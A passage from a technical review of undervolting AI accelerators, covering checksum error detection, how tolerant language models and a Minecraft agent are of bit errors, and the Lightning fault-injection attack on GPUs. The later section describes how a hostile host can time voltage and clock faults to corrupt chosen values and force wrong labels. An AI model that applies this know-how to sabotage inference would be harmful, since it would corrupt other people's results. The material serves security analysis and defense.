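1. Start with 8-bit numbers in the first and last layers and 4-bit numbers elsewhere, and train the network.
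2. If it loses more than 1 percent of its accuracy, give more bits to the layers that take the least time.
3. Set some of the weights to zero, which makes the totals smaller.
4. Compare each layer with the limit. Freeze the weights of those that meet it and retrain the others with the penalty.
5. If a layer still exceeds the limit, slow its clock so that more bits are safe.
6. Try fewer bits in the layers with the highest energy-delay product, and repeat.

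In A2Q+, Colbert and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with 4-bit weights and activations and accumulators of different widths. ResNet-50 reached 76.0 percent accuracy with a 16-bit accumulator, 75.7 percent with 14 bits and 72.0 percent with 12. At the same widths, the smaller ResNet-18 reached 69.8, 67.1 and 56.4 percent. In ResNet-50, the share of weights equal to zero rose from 44 percent with 16 bits to 84 percent with 12. These figures suggest that a large image network could run mostly at 1.8 GHz, where 14 bits are safe, but that using 11 bits throughout would reduce accuracy too much.

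### Which energy saving is the fair one

Maras and colleagues tested two image classifiers of the ResNet family, an image transformer called ViT-B/32 and a small language model, OPT-125M. The image networks stayed within 1 percent of their original accuracy. The language model stayed within one point of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The savings depended heavily on the comparison:

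| Network | Energy saved against 0.7 V at 2 GHz | Energy saved against 0.5 V at 1 GHz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 41% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 20% |
| ViT-B/32 | 38% | 14% |
| OPT-125M | 37% | 12% |

The paper reports an average energy saving of 39 percent against the nominal 0.7 V, but most of this comes from lowering the voltage to 0.5 V and halving the clock speed, which causes no errors and needs no masking or retraining. With the full method, ResNet-50 used 57 percent of its nominal energy, which was 80 percent of what it used on the array running at 0.5 V and half speed. The slower array therefore used about 71 percent of the nominal energy, a saving of 29 percent. The same calculation gives a saving of about 28 percent for the other three networks.

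A saving of 28 or 29 percent is well below the 49 percent that the V² law predicts, partly because the on-chip memory stays at 0.7 V and partly because leakage wastes more energy per operation when each operation takes longer.

The fair comparison depends on whether speed matters. A device with time to spare could simply run at 1 GHz, so the relevant energy saving is 12 to 20 percent. A busy service would need about twice as many arrays at that speed, so the nominal 0.7 V at 2 GHz is the more natural baseline. The new design used 39 percent less energy than this baseline, but its energy-delay product was only 23 percent lower on average, so it took roughly 26 percent longer. Its main benefit is therefore that it recovers much of the speed lost at 0.5 V while using somewhat less energy than the 1 GHz array.

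Part of the 12 to 20 percent gain may come from the narrower arithmetic alone rather than from running past the safe clock speed. Both comparisons use an ordinary 8-bit network with all 24 accumulator bits active as the baseline. A network retrained to fit in 14 bits would probably also save some energy at a safe clock speed with its upper ten bits switched off, but Maras and colleagues do not report that test.

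Their comparison with earlier designs also calls for caution. It lists TE-Drop as saving 45 percent on AlexNet, but ThUnderVolt itself reports 36.3 percent. The designs also differ in manufacturing process, baseline voltage and test network.

The two transformers saved less than the image classifiers because many of their layers needed 6-bit or 8-bit weights. Those layers also needed more accumulator bits, so many had to run at 1.4 to 1.8 GHz. OPT-125M has only 125 million parameters, and the study did not test whether much larger language models would tolerate the same limits.

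### How often circuits use their slowest paths

These designs are also relevant to the disagreement from the first section. ThUnderVolt assumes that circuits rarely use their slowest paths, but Maras and colleagues argue that the worst case is normal in a systolic array.

The strongest evidence that not every addition uses the slowest path comes from *READ*. It reduced the timing error rate by an average factor of 7.8 by changing only the order of the additions, with the same circuits and the same numbers. Zhang and Garg found a similar effect when comparing two's complement with sign-magnitude notation. The worst-case delay was the same for both, but with small negative weights the average delay was much shorter in sign-magnitude.

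*Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* (Nadeem, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) reports the delays of more than 500,000 multiply-accumulate operations simulated near the threshold voltage. About 80 percent finished within the clock period, many of them at about 65 percent of it. Another 15 to 20 percent finished late, typically at about 120 percent of the period. The inputs were random, so the proportions may differ in a trained network.

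Both sides can be partly right because an array contains so many units. If 1 percent of operations are slow and they occur independently, the chance that none of 1,024 units has a slow operation in a given cycle is about 0.003 percent. Each unit would then rarely have a slow operation, but almost every cycle would include one somewhere in the array. In *A Dynamic Timing Enhanced DNN Accelerator With Compute-Adaptive Elastic Clock Chain Technique*, Jia, Ju and Gu (2021) report both that the spare time in each cycle shrinks on a large array and that it depends strongly on the numbers in the calculation.

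Slow operations may not be independent, however. Nadeem and colleagues designed an array that predicts slow operations from the bits of the weights and activations and gives them one or two extra clock cycles. The slowest operation in each step delays the whole array, so if slow operations were spread evenly over thousands of units, nearly every step would need extra time. In their simulations, the array needed an average of only 0.24 to 0.40 extra cycles per step, even at 2.15 times the original clock speed. This suggests slow operations cluster in certain steps, although the study does not test that explanation.

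Manufacturing variation supports a narrower version of the claim by Maras and colleagues. A unit with unusually slow transistors will fail to finish within the clock period on more kinds of input than its neighbors, and will fail each time those inputs recur. The FPGA tests, in which the same inputs produced the same wrong outputs, are consistent with this.

Masking works under either view because it discards the unsafe bits whether or not they are wrong. TE-Drop depends more on which view is correct. If one unit failed on nearly every input, the next unit would have to skip nearly every product, effectively deleting the second unit's weight from the network.

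## Checksums and error limits for language models and robots

TE-Drop, accumulator masks and the other designs described so far require changes to the chip's circuits. On an existing chip, software can find wrong results by comparing a few extra sums with the finished matrix product, and a user can lower the voltage until the sums stop matching. But lowering the voltage saves little energy if the chip has to repeat its work after every error. Researchers have therefore studied which errors in language models and robot controllers need repair.

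### How a matrix checksum works

Huang and Abraham introduced the method in 1984 under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance. Adding up the rows of a matrix before a multiplication gives the same totals as adding up the rows of the product afterwards. The multiplication from the FPGA experiment shows this, with column sums under the first matrix and the product:

```
   7  11       5  53       222   580
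  13  23   ×  17  19   =   456  1126
  ------                   ---------
  20  34                   678  1706
```

Multiplying the sums 20 and 34 by the second matrix gives 20 × 5 + 34 × 17 = 678 and 20 × 53 + 34 × 19 = 1,706. These predictions match the column sums of the product.

Suppose that a timing error flips bit 7 of the bottom-right result, so that 1,126 becomes 1,254. The second column now adds up to 1,834 instead of 1,706, so it contains an error of 128. The expected row totals, calculated the same way, are 802 and 1,582, but the second row now adds up to 1,710, which is also 128 too many. The wrong entry must be in the second row and second column, and subtracting 128 corrects it.

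Two errors can cancel. If bit 9 flips in both entries of the second column, 580 falls by 512 to 68 and 1,126 rises by 512 to 1,638, so the column still adds up to 1,706. The row check would catch this pair, because the rows would add up to 290 and 2,094. Errors escape both checks only if they cancel in every row and every column, which takes at least four errors. Some designs check only the columns to save hardware.

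In *DRIFT*, Wen, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that timing errors are nearly random and therefore cancel each other too rarely to matter. Real timing errors often repeat, so an input that produces a canceling pair once might produce the same pair again.

The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two N by N matrices takes N³ multiplications, and predicting the column sums takes another N². That is 50 percent more multiplications for the 2 by 2 example but only 0.4 percent more when N is 256. Weights stay fixed while a trained network is in use, so software can add them up once in advance.

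### Finding the lowest working voltage in software

Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues (2024), in *Shavette*, used checksums to undervolt a commercial graphics card, whose model they do not name. They wrote new versions of two image classifiers, the small LeNet and the much larger VGG-16, that calculate checksums alongside the results of each layer. The system works in a loop:

1. The computer's main processor sets the card's voltage and leaves the clock speed unchanged.
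2. The card runs the network and returns its prediction with the checksums.
3. If the checksums match, the processor accepts the prediction and can try a lower voltage.
4. If they do not match, the processor raises the voltage slightly and repeats the run.

Checksums work only for matrix multiplications, convolutions and other linear operations. The card therefore calculated the remaining steps, such as activation functions, twice with different code and compared the answers. This doubled the computation for those steps, but they make up only a few percent of the work. Errors always appeared in the linear operations first.

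On VGG-16, the checks allowed these settings:

| Clock | Lowest voltage without detected errors | Power at default voltage | Power at lowest voltage | Reported energy saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,820 MHz | 0.850 V | 141 W | 116 W | 18% |
| 1,780 MHz | 0.835 V | 142 W | 110 W | 21% |
| 1,680 MHz | 0.800 V | 137 W | 107 W | 25% |

The 25 percent energy saving is doubtful. A card that draws 107 W for the reported 190 milliseconds uses 20.3 joules per image, not the 19.0 joules in the paper, which would reduce the saving to about 22 percent. The checks increased the run time of VGG-16 by about 3.5 percent. LeNet's run time increased more, by 7 percent, because its matrices are smaller.

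At 1,780 MHz the default voltage was 0.96 V, so the guardband for VGG-16 was 13 percent, within the range of the older Nvidia cards. LeNet ran at voltages as low as 0.812 V at the same clock speed, which again shows that Vmin can depend on the program.

Floating-point rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even when there is no error. Rinkinen and colleagues counted a difference above 10⁻¹³ as an error and found that a stricter limit caused constant false alarms. A limit that small suggests 64-bit numbers, which neural networks rarely use. The shorter formats common in AI would need a looser limit, which would let larger errors pass.

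A checksum reveals an error only after it has happened, and it cannot prevent a crash. On this card, the first errors appeared well above the crash voltage, which left the software time to react. The margin between the first errors and a crash may be smaller on other hardware. In the FPGA radio decoder, it was only 13 mV at the slowest clock speed.

### Building the check into the array

In *SCISSORS*, Aliagha, Safarpour and colleagues (2025) moved the checksum calculation into the systolic array and tested the design on a Zynq chip, which combines processor cores with an FPGA. The check added 11 percent overhead to a 32 by 32 array and 8 percent to a 64 by 64 array, and undervolting nearly doubled energy efficiency.

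Razor flip-flops monitor individual signals, but this check tests the final result, so it can also detect errors that begin in the on-chip memory or supporting circuits. Designers can add it in an ordinary hardware description language, without changing individual gates or transistors. In the experiments, the system also adjusted its voltage as the temperature changed. A fixed voltage would miss some power savings, because a warmer chip can need less voltage when it runs near the threshold, as tests of image classifiers on FPGAs showed.

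### Which parts of a language model are fragile

Repeating a calculation after every error requires more computation as the voltage falls. A 256 by 256 matrix product with 32-bit results contains about 2.1 million bits. At a bit error rate (the share of result bits that are wrong) of one in 100 million, about 2 percent of such products contain an error. At one in a million, 88 percent do, so the chip would repeat nearly all its work.

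Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, looked for errors that a language model can tolerate. They flipped random bits in the matrix products of OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, which have 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The inputs to these products were 8-bit integers and the results were 32-bit integers.

Both models are stacks of similar blocks. Each block starts with attention, which lets every token (a word or part of a word) collect information from earlier tokens. Attention uses four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O, and O produces its final output. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Its last matrix is called FC2 in OPT and Down in LLaMA.

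O, FC2 and Down were far more sensitive to errors than the other matrices. Xie and colleagues attribute this to normalization, a step that follows all three and rescales a token's values using their average size and spread. One huge error therefore distorts every value. For example, normalization turns the values 1, −1, 2 and −2 into about 0.63, −0.63, 1.26 and −1.26. If a timing error changes the last value to 1,000, the first three become −0.577, −0.581 and −0.574. These three values were correct before normalization, but afterward they are almost identical and carry little information.

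Errors in K do less damage partly because the chip converts its results back to 8 bits. Anything outside the 8-bit range becomes the largest or smallest allowed value, so even a very large error has a limited effect.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models that used 16-bit floating-point numbers. They also found that Down was the most fragile part. Errors there in the last block lowered accuracy on a question-answering test from 82–85 percent to 72–77 percent. They offer a different explanation, arguing that Down concentrates errors because it compresses many values into fewer. But compression cannot be the whole explanation, because O leaves the number of values unchanged and was still among the most sensitive parts in *ReaLM*.

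The two studies also differ on which blocks are most vulnerable. Early blocks were somewhat more vulnerable in *ReaLM*, while Huang and colleagues saw the largest losses in the last three or four. The difference may come from the number of errors. Later blocks can smooth out a single flipped bit from an early block before it reaches the output, but they may not be able to smooth out many errors.

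In *ReaLM*, errors did more harm while the model processed the prompt than while it generated the answer. A model stores intermediate results from the prompt and reuses them for every new token, so errors in those results persist throughout the answer.

### Repairing only the errors that matter

In the less sensitive parts, the models tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors caused serious damage. The more sensitive parts, O, FC2 and Down, tolerated only small errors.

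*ReaLM* turns these findings into a rule for when to repeat a multiplication. The hardware adds up the differences between the predicted and actual checksums to get a total deviation, M. If n errors of equal size m cause it, then M = n × m. In the experiments, the damage was acceptable when

log₂ n > a × log₂ M − b

where a and b are constants fitted to each part of the model, and a is greater than 1. Replacing n with M / m and rearranging gives a limit on the size of each error:

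log₂ m < b − (a − 1) × log₂ M

The limit becomes stricter as the total deviation grows. With made-up values of a = 2 and b = 30, a total deviation of 65,536 would allow errors below 16,384. A total of about a million would allow only errors below 1,024.

The hardware counts the checksum differences above this limit. If the count exceeds a set number, the chip repeats the multiplication at nominal voltage. Otherwise, it keeps the result. The count is approximate because several errors in one column appear as a single difference.

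The researchers designed a 256 by 256 array in a 14-nanometer process, with a nominal voltage of 0.9 V and a 2 GHz clock. The checking circuits added about 1.4 percent to the array's area and 1.8 percent to its power. In simulations, errors in K of OPT-1.3B at 0.72 V raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. With errors in V of LLaMA-3-8B at 0.70 V, protection reduced the accuracy loss from 7.64 to 0.47 percent.

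The best voltage and the energy saving varied widely between parts:

| Part of the model | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | 0.70 V, 29% saved | 0.71 V, 24% saved |
| K | 0.72 V, 23% saved | 0.72 V, 24% saved |
| V | 0.65 V, 36% saved | 0.70 V, 25% saved |
| O | 0.82 V, 3% saved | 0.83 V, 2% saved |
| Start of the feed-forward network | 0.75 V, 15% saved | 0.77–0.78 V, 10–17% saved |
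| End of the feed-forward network (FC2 or Down) | 0.83 V, 3% saved | 0.83 V, 3% saved |

These savings are relative to earlier protection methods, not to an unprotected chip at nominal voltage. The largest savings apply to small parts of the model. In LLaMA-3-8B, the three feed-forward matrices account for about 80 percent of the multiplications with weights. Weighting each matrix's saving by its share of those multiplications gives an average of about 11 percent, while the best result *ReaLM* reports is 36 percent. The errors would also add up if all parts ran at their lowest voltages at the same time.

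O, FC2 and Down seem to tolerate little voltage reduction beyond the guardband. The slowest path in the array took 439 picoseconds of the 500-picosecond clock period. Using the first section's delay formula and example values, that path would take longer than the clock period below about 0.81 V, which is close to the best voltages for these components.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler form of selective protection that applies ordinary checksums only to the parts that proved fragile in their bit-flip tests. Covering about 31 percent of the matrix work prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss. They did not test undervolting, and repairs could still become too frequent at low voltages.

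*DRIFT* replaces wrong results with older ones instead of recomputing them. It applies to diffusion models, image generators that start with random noise and remove it over many steps. Values change little from one step to the next, so a saved value from up to ten steps earlier can replace a wrong one. The first two steps and one especially sensitive layer run at nominal voltage.

In simulations of a 14-nanometer accelerator, this saved an average of 36 percent of the energy at 0.68 V with almost no loss of image quality. About 0.3 percent of result bits were wrong at that voltage. By a rough calculation, nearly nine in ten rows and columns of a 32 by 32 block would contain a large error. *DRIFT* replaces every value where a flagged row and column cross, so about three quarters of the block would come from an earlier step. The method therefore relies heavily on the values changing slowly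 between steps, and a language model has no comparable earlier copy of each result.

### A language model that plans and a smaller network that acts

Xie and colleagues extended this work to robots and game-playing agents in *CREATE*. Their main test system was JARVIS-1, which plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, divides a task such as obtaining a stone pickaxe into smaller jobs. Its controller, a network with 61 million parameters, then uses the job description and the screen image to choose each action. A job usually takes hundreds of actions.

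The planner's success rate dropped sharply at a bit error rate of about two in 100 million, while the controller's dropped at about one in 10,000, a rate 5,000 times higher. Even at the planner's lower rate, each plan would still contain several hundred wrong bits, based on a rough count of the values the planner calculates.

The planner is more fragile partly because a single bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions. The controller makes a new decision at every step, so it can often correct a mistake, and several actions may be acceptable at once. The planner is also more fragile because, like other large language models, it produces a few values much larger than the rest, and these outliers largely determine the normalization. In one example, a single error raised the average used for normalization in the planner from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller has no such outliers, and its O matrix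 was hardly more sensitive to errors than its K matrix.

The controller's tolerance for bit errors varied by task. Success at collecting logs or stone fell abruptly above one wrong bit in 10,000, while success at hunting chickens or collecting wool fell more gradually. Chopping a tree requires repeated strikes at the same block, and a wrong move can interrupt them. Errors mattered less while the agent was looking for a tree.

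### What random bit flips can show

All these tolerance figures come from flipping bits at random at a chosen rate, with every bit equally likely to flip. This method suits comparisons between parts of a system because every part is tested the same way. The gap between the planner and the controller is so large that a moderately inaccurate error model would probably not reverse it.

To estimate energy savings, Xie and colleagues used a more detailed model from their 22-nanometer design. It gives each bit of the 24-bit accumulator its own error rate at each voltage. On one Minecraft task, both models produced similar trends. This suggests that the results do not depend much on which bits fail.

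Errors are still random in both models, so neither reproduces timing errors that recur with the same inputs. This could matter most for the controller, whose error tolerance depends on correcting a mistake at the next step. If the agent receives almost the same image again, the same error might recur, and the agent could repeat the wrong move.

Random flips also do not reflect differences between layers and slow units, even though Maras and colleagues found that one faulty MAC unit could ruin an image classifier. An average error rate for the whole chip therefore cannot predict the voltage at which a particular robot will fail. It also does not cover control logic failures, which made the chip in *VeSGA* hang.

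### Protecting the planner and the controller

*CREATE* combines changes to the circuits, the language model and how the agent uses voltage. The circuit change is a range check. Normal results of a matrix multiplication stay within known limits, while an error in a high-order bit usually pushes a result far outside them. A comparator at the bottom of each column replaces any result outside the limits with zero. The correct value is lost, but zero is usually much closer to it than the faulty result was.

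This check added only about 0.1 percent to the array's area and power. At a bit error rate of one in 100,000, it raised the planner's success rate at obtaining a wooden pickaxe from 0 to 85 percent, and a stone one from 0 to 83 percent.

The range check has to allow values as large as the planner's outliers, so errors up to that size can pass. The second change spreads the outliers across many values by multiplying the weights by a Hadamard matrix, a grid of positive and negative numbers of equal size. For two values, this means dividing their sum and difference by √2, so 100 and 2 become 72.1 and 69.3. The planner has 4,096 values per token, so a lone outlier of 100 would be spread across all of them, each with a size of about 1.6.

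Software does this before the model is deployed and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, so the correct output stays the same and the chip does no extra work. Without the outliers, the range check can use tighter limits. With both changes, the agent obtained the stone pickaxe in 90.4 percent of runs when one bit in a million was wrong, and in 85.6 percent when one bit in 100 was wrong.

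Fixing the error rate in advance weakens this result. Zhang and colleagues showed in *READ* that timing errors depend on the numbers in the calculation. Rotating the weights changes those numbers, so it might raise or lower the error rate at a given voltage, but *CREATE* does not report testing this.

The third change lowers the controller's voltage when its next action matters less. The measure is entropy, which is high when many actions look equally good. Entropy is 1.39 when four actions are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has a 97 percent probability and the other three have 1 percent each. It is typically high when the agent is looking for a tree and low when it is chopping one down.

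A separate network with 55,000 parameters predicts the entropy from the image and the job description. It runs at nominal voltage, so timing errors should not distort its prediction. Every five steps, the system updates the controller's voltage to a value between 0.6 V and 0.9 V. Changing the voltage takes at most 540 nanoseconds, while one controller decision takes almost a millisecond.

### Success rates and energy savings

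At a constant 0.75 V, the unprotected agent almost never completed its tasks. The range check restored an average of 71 percent of its error-free success rate over eight Minecraft tasks, and adding the rotated weights raised this to 97 percent. Failure also wastes energy, because an agent with bad instructions keeps acting until it reaches the 12,000-step limit.

Xie and colleagues then looked for the lowest voltages that preserved the success rate. Together, the three changes cut computation energy by an average of 40.6 percent compared with nominal voltage. The range check contributed 11.1 percentage points, the rotated weights 18.8 and the variable voltage 10.7. By the V² law, running at a constant 0.69 V would save the same amount of energy.

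The team repeated each test at least 100 times. With 100 runs and a success rate near 90 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about six percentage points, so the tests could have missed a small loss.

The changes also saved energy in planners and controllers from other systems, on simulated robot tasks such as putting a bottle on a cabinet or opening a drawer. The average saving was 50.7 percent for the planners and 39.3 percent for the controllers.

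*CREATE* reports about 35 percent less energy use than the best existing method on the two pickaxe tasks. Below 0.85 V, a checksum method that ignores small errors needed repairs so often that its overhead became too high, and ThUnderVolt lost too much accuracy. The test may have been unfair to ThUnderVolt because the simulations added errors to finished results, while ThUnderVolt's TE-Drop technique works earlier, on partial sums, where it has to discard only one product.

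The saving for the whole chip was smaller, at 30 to 37 percent, because memory also uses energy. The paper estimates that a robot's battery would last 15 to 30 percent longer, assuming computing uses about as much energy as the motors or more. If computing uses half of a robot's energy and the chip saves a third of that, total consumption falls by about 17 percent and the battery lasts 20 percent longer. The researchers did not test the estimate on a physical robot.

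## Lightning: attacking image classifiers through a graphics card's power controls

The error tolerances measured for language models and robots are based on random errors, but an attacker who can cause timing errors may be able to place them where they do the most damage. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) did this to small image classifiers on three Nvidia graphics cards, using only the software that controls a card's voltage and clock. Untargeted faults lowered the accuracy of four networks by 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. When the researchers timed the faults to hit the most influential values, accuracy fell by an average of 64.5 points.

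### Earlier attacks on encryption

Attacks through power controls began on ordinary processors. Tang and colleagues used a phone's frequency and voltage settings to infer encryption keys held in TrustZone, a part of Arm processors that isolates secrets from the operating system. In 2020, *V0LTpwn*, by Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, and *Plundervolt* showed that software could also corrupt calculations on Intel processors by lowering the voltage.

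Sabbagh and colleagues introduced the first such attack on a graphics card, called "overdrive", in 2020. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes how the host computer sent the card combinations of voltage and frequency outside its specification, causing random faults while a kernel ran. The attack targeted encryption on an AMD card. In a follow-up, Sabbagh and colleagues improved the timing of the faults, studied which ones led to silent data corruption, and made an image classifier give wrong labels.

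Encryption is an easier target than a neural network. One wrong bit in the middle of an encryption can produce an output that reveals part of the key when an attacker compares it with the correct output. In a network, later layers usually absorb a random error, so Qiu and colleagues had to find out which errors would affect the output.

### What the attacker controls

Cloud companies rent out graphics cards as part of virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share hardware. Host software called a hypervisor runs these virtual machines. A customer may have reason to distrust the hypervisor, because the cloud company is untrustworthy or another customer has broken into the hypervisor.

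Several research designs address this by preventing the hypervisor from reading or changing a customer's memory, including memory on the graphics card. But the hypervisor still schedules work on the card and manages its power. Qiu and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, who controls the voltage and frequency but cannot see the victim's network or data. The attack does not require a software bug or manipulated images.

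Timing errors can make the network return a wrong label while everything appears to work. A hostile host could also switch the card off, but the customer would notice.

### Why isolated memory does not protect arithmetic

Memory isolation controls which program may read or write each address, so it doesn't stop timing errors. The victim's own program multiplies and adds numbers, the result misses the clock edge, and the program stores the wrong value at an address it is allowed to use. Encryption doesn't help either, because the card has to decrypt numbers before it can calculate with them, and a timing error can corrupt the result before any encryption afterward.

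Qiu and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep both voltage and frequency within their permitted ranges and still cause errors if the hardware does not check the combination.

### Undirected and directed faults

In the first experiment, the researchers caused faults without controlling where they occurred. They then looked for the intermediate values in each network where a flipped bit would worsen the answer most. They chose only ten of these values as targets and timed the faults to occur while the network was calculating them.

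There were two versions of the directed attack. In one, the attacker knew which image the network was processing and chose the targets for that image. In the other, the same targets had to serve for every image. The undirected test used a GeForce GTX 1650, so the fairest comparison is with the directed results on that card:

| Network and images | Normal accuracy | Points lost, undirected faults | Points lost, same targets for all images | Points lost, targets chosen for each image |
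| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 1.9 | 64.7 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 97.6% | 3.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 6.8 | 63.0 | 72.7 |

Across all three cards, the average loss was 67.7 points with targets chosen for each image and 61.3 points with fixed targets, so knowing the image helped the attacker only a little. The 64.5-point figure is the average of the two. In the journal version, also titled *Lightning*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2023) report a slightly higher average loss of 69.1 percent.

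The paper does not report how many faults occurred in the undirected runs. If there were fewer than in the directed runs, the number of faults, not just their position, would explain part of the difference. Comparing ten faults at random positions with ten at chosen ones would be a cleaner test. Still, when the attacker knew the image, losses were 11 to 38 times as large in the directed runs as in the undirected ones, and position probably explains most of that difference.

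Other work supports the low figures for undirected faults. Omidi and colleagues found that a trained network had almost the same accuracy at their RTX 3090's lowest stable voltage as at its nominal voltage. Their test is milder than Lightning, which briefly pushes a card past the point where it is stable.

### Average and worst-case tolerance

A network can tolerate nearly every error and still be easy to attack. Suppose it calculates a million intermediate values for each image, and an error in any one of 100 of them would change the label. A random fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one of the 100, so ten random faults would change the label for about 0.1 percent of images. An attacker who could choose which value to corrupt would need only one fault, whereas it would take about 7,000 random faults to have an even chance of changing the label.

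The effect of an error also depends on which bit flips. In 32-bit floating-point format, 0.5 changes by about 0.00000006 if the lowest mantissa bit flips, but becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the highest exponent bit flips. Lightning could target a particular value but could not choose which of its bits flipped. In simulations on LeNet-5, flipping chosen bits did more damage than flipping random bits in chosen values, so an attack that could choose the bit would probably be more damaging.

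Tests with random faults are still useful for estimating how well a network will tolerate undervolting or ageing, where nobody chooses the errors. They measure average tolerance, not the most damage an attacker could do. The robot controller in *CREATE*, for example, tolerated one wrong bit in 10,000, but far fewer errors might make it fail if an attacker could choose them.

Undirected errors can also be severe. In simulations by Maras and colleagues, a single faulty MAC unit ruined ResNet-50. That unit failed repeatedly and made large errors in an integer accumulator, whereas the faults in Lightning were brief and affected floating-point numbers.

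### Forcing a chosen label

An attacker may want a specific wrong answer, such as one person's face recognized as another's. Qiu and colleagues tested this kind of attack with LeNet-5 on the GTX 1650. For each of the ten digits, they tried 100 times to make the network output each of the nine others. On average, 67.9 percent of the attempts succeeded, compared with the 11 percent expected if the wrong digit were chosen at random.

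The hardest label to force was 0, with a success rate of 56.7 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for the others. The authors suggest this is because a handwritten 0 looks less like the other digits. By comparison, they say adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, succeed about 98 percent of the time. An attacker can change every pixel of such an image and refine it over many tries, while a fault has to occur during one short calculation.

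The last step of a classifier may be an even better target, because no later layer can absorb an error there. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) made an FPGA accelerator output labels they had chosen by causing a single clock fault during the step that picks the class with the highest score. Their result also shows that directed timing faults can work on hardware other than graphics cards.

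### How realistic the test was

The three cards were a GeForce MX230 (a laptop chip), a GTX 1050 and a GTX 1650. All are inexpensive consumer products that lack the dedicated matrix-multiplication units in Nvidia's data-center chips. Data-center chips also run far more calculations at once and manage power differently, so it could be harder to target a specific value on them.

The networks and datasets were small by 2021 standards. LeNet-5 dates from the 1990s and has about 60,000 parameters. The digit and photograph datasets each have ten classes, and the photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels. The face dataset has 165 pictures of 15 people, so misclassifying one more picture lowers accuracy by at least 0.6 percentage points. MobileNet's 6.8-point drop under undirected faults therefore represents at most about 11 pictures.

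The researchers could find no open-source version of the isolation designs, so they tested the attack on a substitute instead of a working secure cloud. They built a layer that encrypted communication with the host and ran each network in a container on a Windows computer. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but it shares the host's operating system and is less isolated than a virtual machine. This difference has little bearing on the basic claim, because memory isolation doesn't affect how fast a circuit settles. However, the attack could be harder to time on a real cloud server, which might be running other customers' work, and the host might not know when the victim's calculation starts.

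The most serious problem is that the attacker has no access to the network's weights or structure under the threat model, but choosing the targets requires the network itself, along with suitable images and their correct labels. Qiu and colleagues also ran the network beforehand to measure when each target would come up, and they adjusted the attack by observing how far accuracy fell.

An attacker would therefore need a copy of the network to practice on. Getting one is plausible if the customer uses a publicly available model without changing it, which is common, but much less plausible if the model is private and its weights never leave the protected memory. The experiment shows that memory isolation cannot guarantee correct results, but it does not establish that an attacker could aim faults at a network when they can see only its inputs and outputs.

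Many attempts also crashed the card or left it unresponsive, a common problem in undervolting experiments. The paper does not report how often this happened during the final attacks or how the success rates counted such runs. Repeated unexplained crashes would probably make a customer suspicious and could interrupt other work on the same machine.

The journal version's abstract drops the references to cloud computing and describes Lightning as an attack on graphics cards used for deep learning. The experiments support that description better, since they included thorough tests of the cards but only an imitation of the cloud setting.

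### No known test on data-center chips or language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Lightning on a data-center GPU or a language model. Wang and Oswald wrote in 2024 that the security of language models on multi-GPU systems was largely unexplored.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) comes closer to the question, but it used software to flip bits in the instructions that a GPU executes for a language model. It can therefore show what happens after a fault, but not whether an attacker could cause that fault by changing the voltage or clock. It also counts any changed token as silent data corruption, even if the answer's meaning stays the same.

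Another kind of attack provides evidence that language models can fail badly when someone chooses the errors. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that researchers reduced a language model's accuracy from 80 percent to zero on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, by manipulating its memory. Their method started with bit flips in the memory chips, so the result doesn't show how easily timing errors could cause the same failure.

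The two kinds of attack also need different defenses. For an earlier attack on GPU memory, Nvidia recommended turning on error-correcting codes, which can slow machine learning by up to 10 percent, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects*. These codes protect only stored data, so they would not detect a wrong sum from an arithmetic circuit.

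### Refusing unsafe settings

The most direct defense is a chip that accepts only safe pairs of voltage and frequency. Qiu and colleagues propose a fixed table of such pairs and say the hardware has to enforce it, because a hostile hypervisor could change a table in the driver. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and could not rule out errors under all conditions.

Restricting the range of settings is not a sufficient defense by itself. The MX230 offered the attackers fewer combinations of settings than the other cards, which the paper gives as the main reason it was less affected. But with targets chosen for each image, its networks still lost an average of 61 points, compared with 71 on the GTX 1050 and 72 on the GTX 1650.

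Makers can also lock the controls. After the attacks on its processors, Intel added a firmware setting that disables the software interface for changing voltage. It also updated the processor so that attestation, a signed report on the state of the machine, includes this setting. A customer can then check that the interface is off before sending any data. Wang and Oswald suggest a similar approach for GPUs. Cloud operators would lose a way to tune power use, although the chip could still adjust itself within safe limits.

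How much an attacker can do depends on the processor's design. In a bachelor's thesis, Rabich partly reproduced the attack on Intel processors but considered it unlikely to work on AMD's Zen processors.

A software lock does not stop someone who can reach the circuit board and change the supply voltage directly. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reported in November 2026 that a hobbyist had unlocked disabled features on a recent card this way. Cloud companies have physical access to their servers, so a customer who distrusts the company needs more than a software lock.

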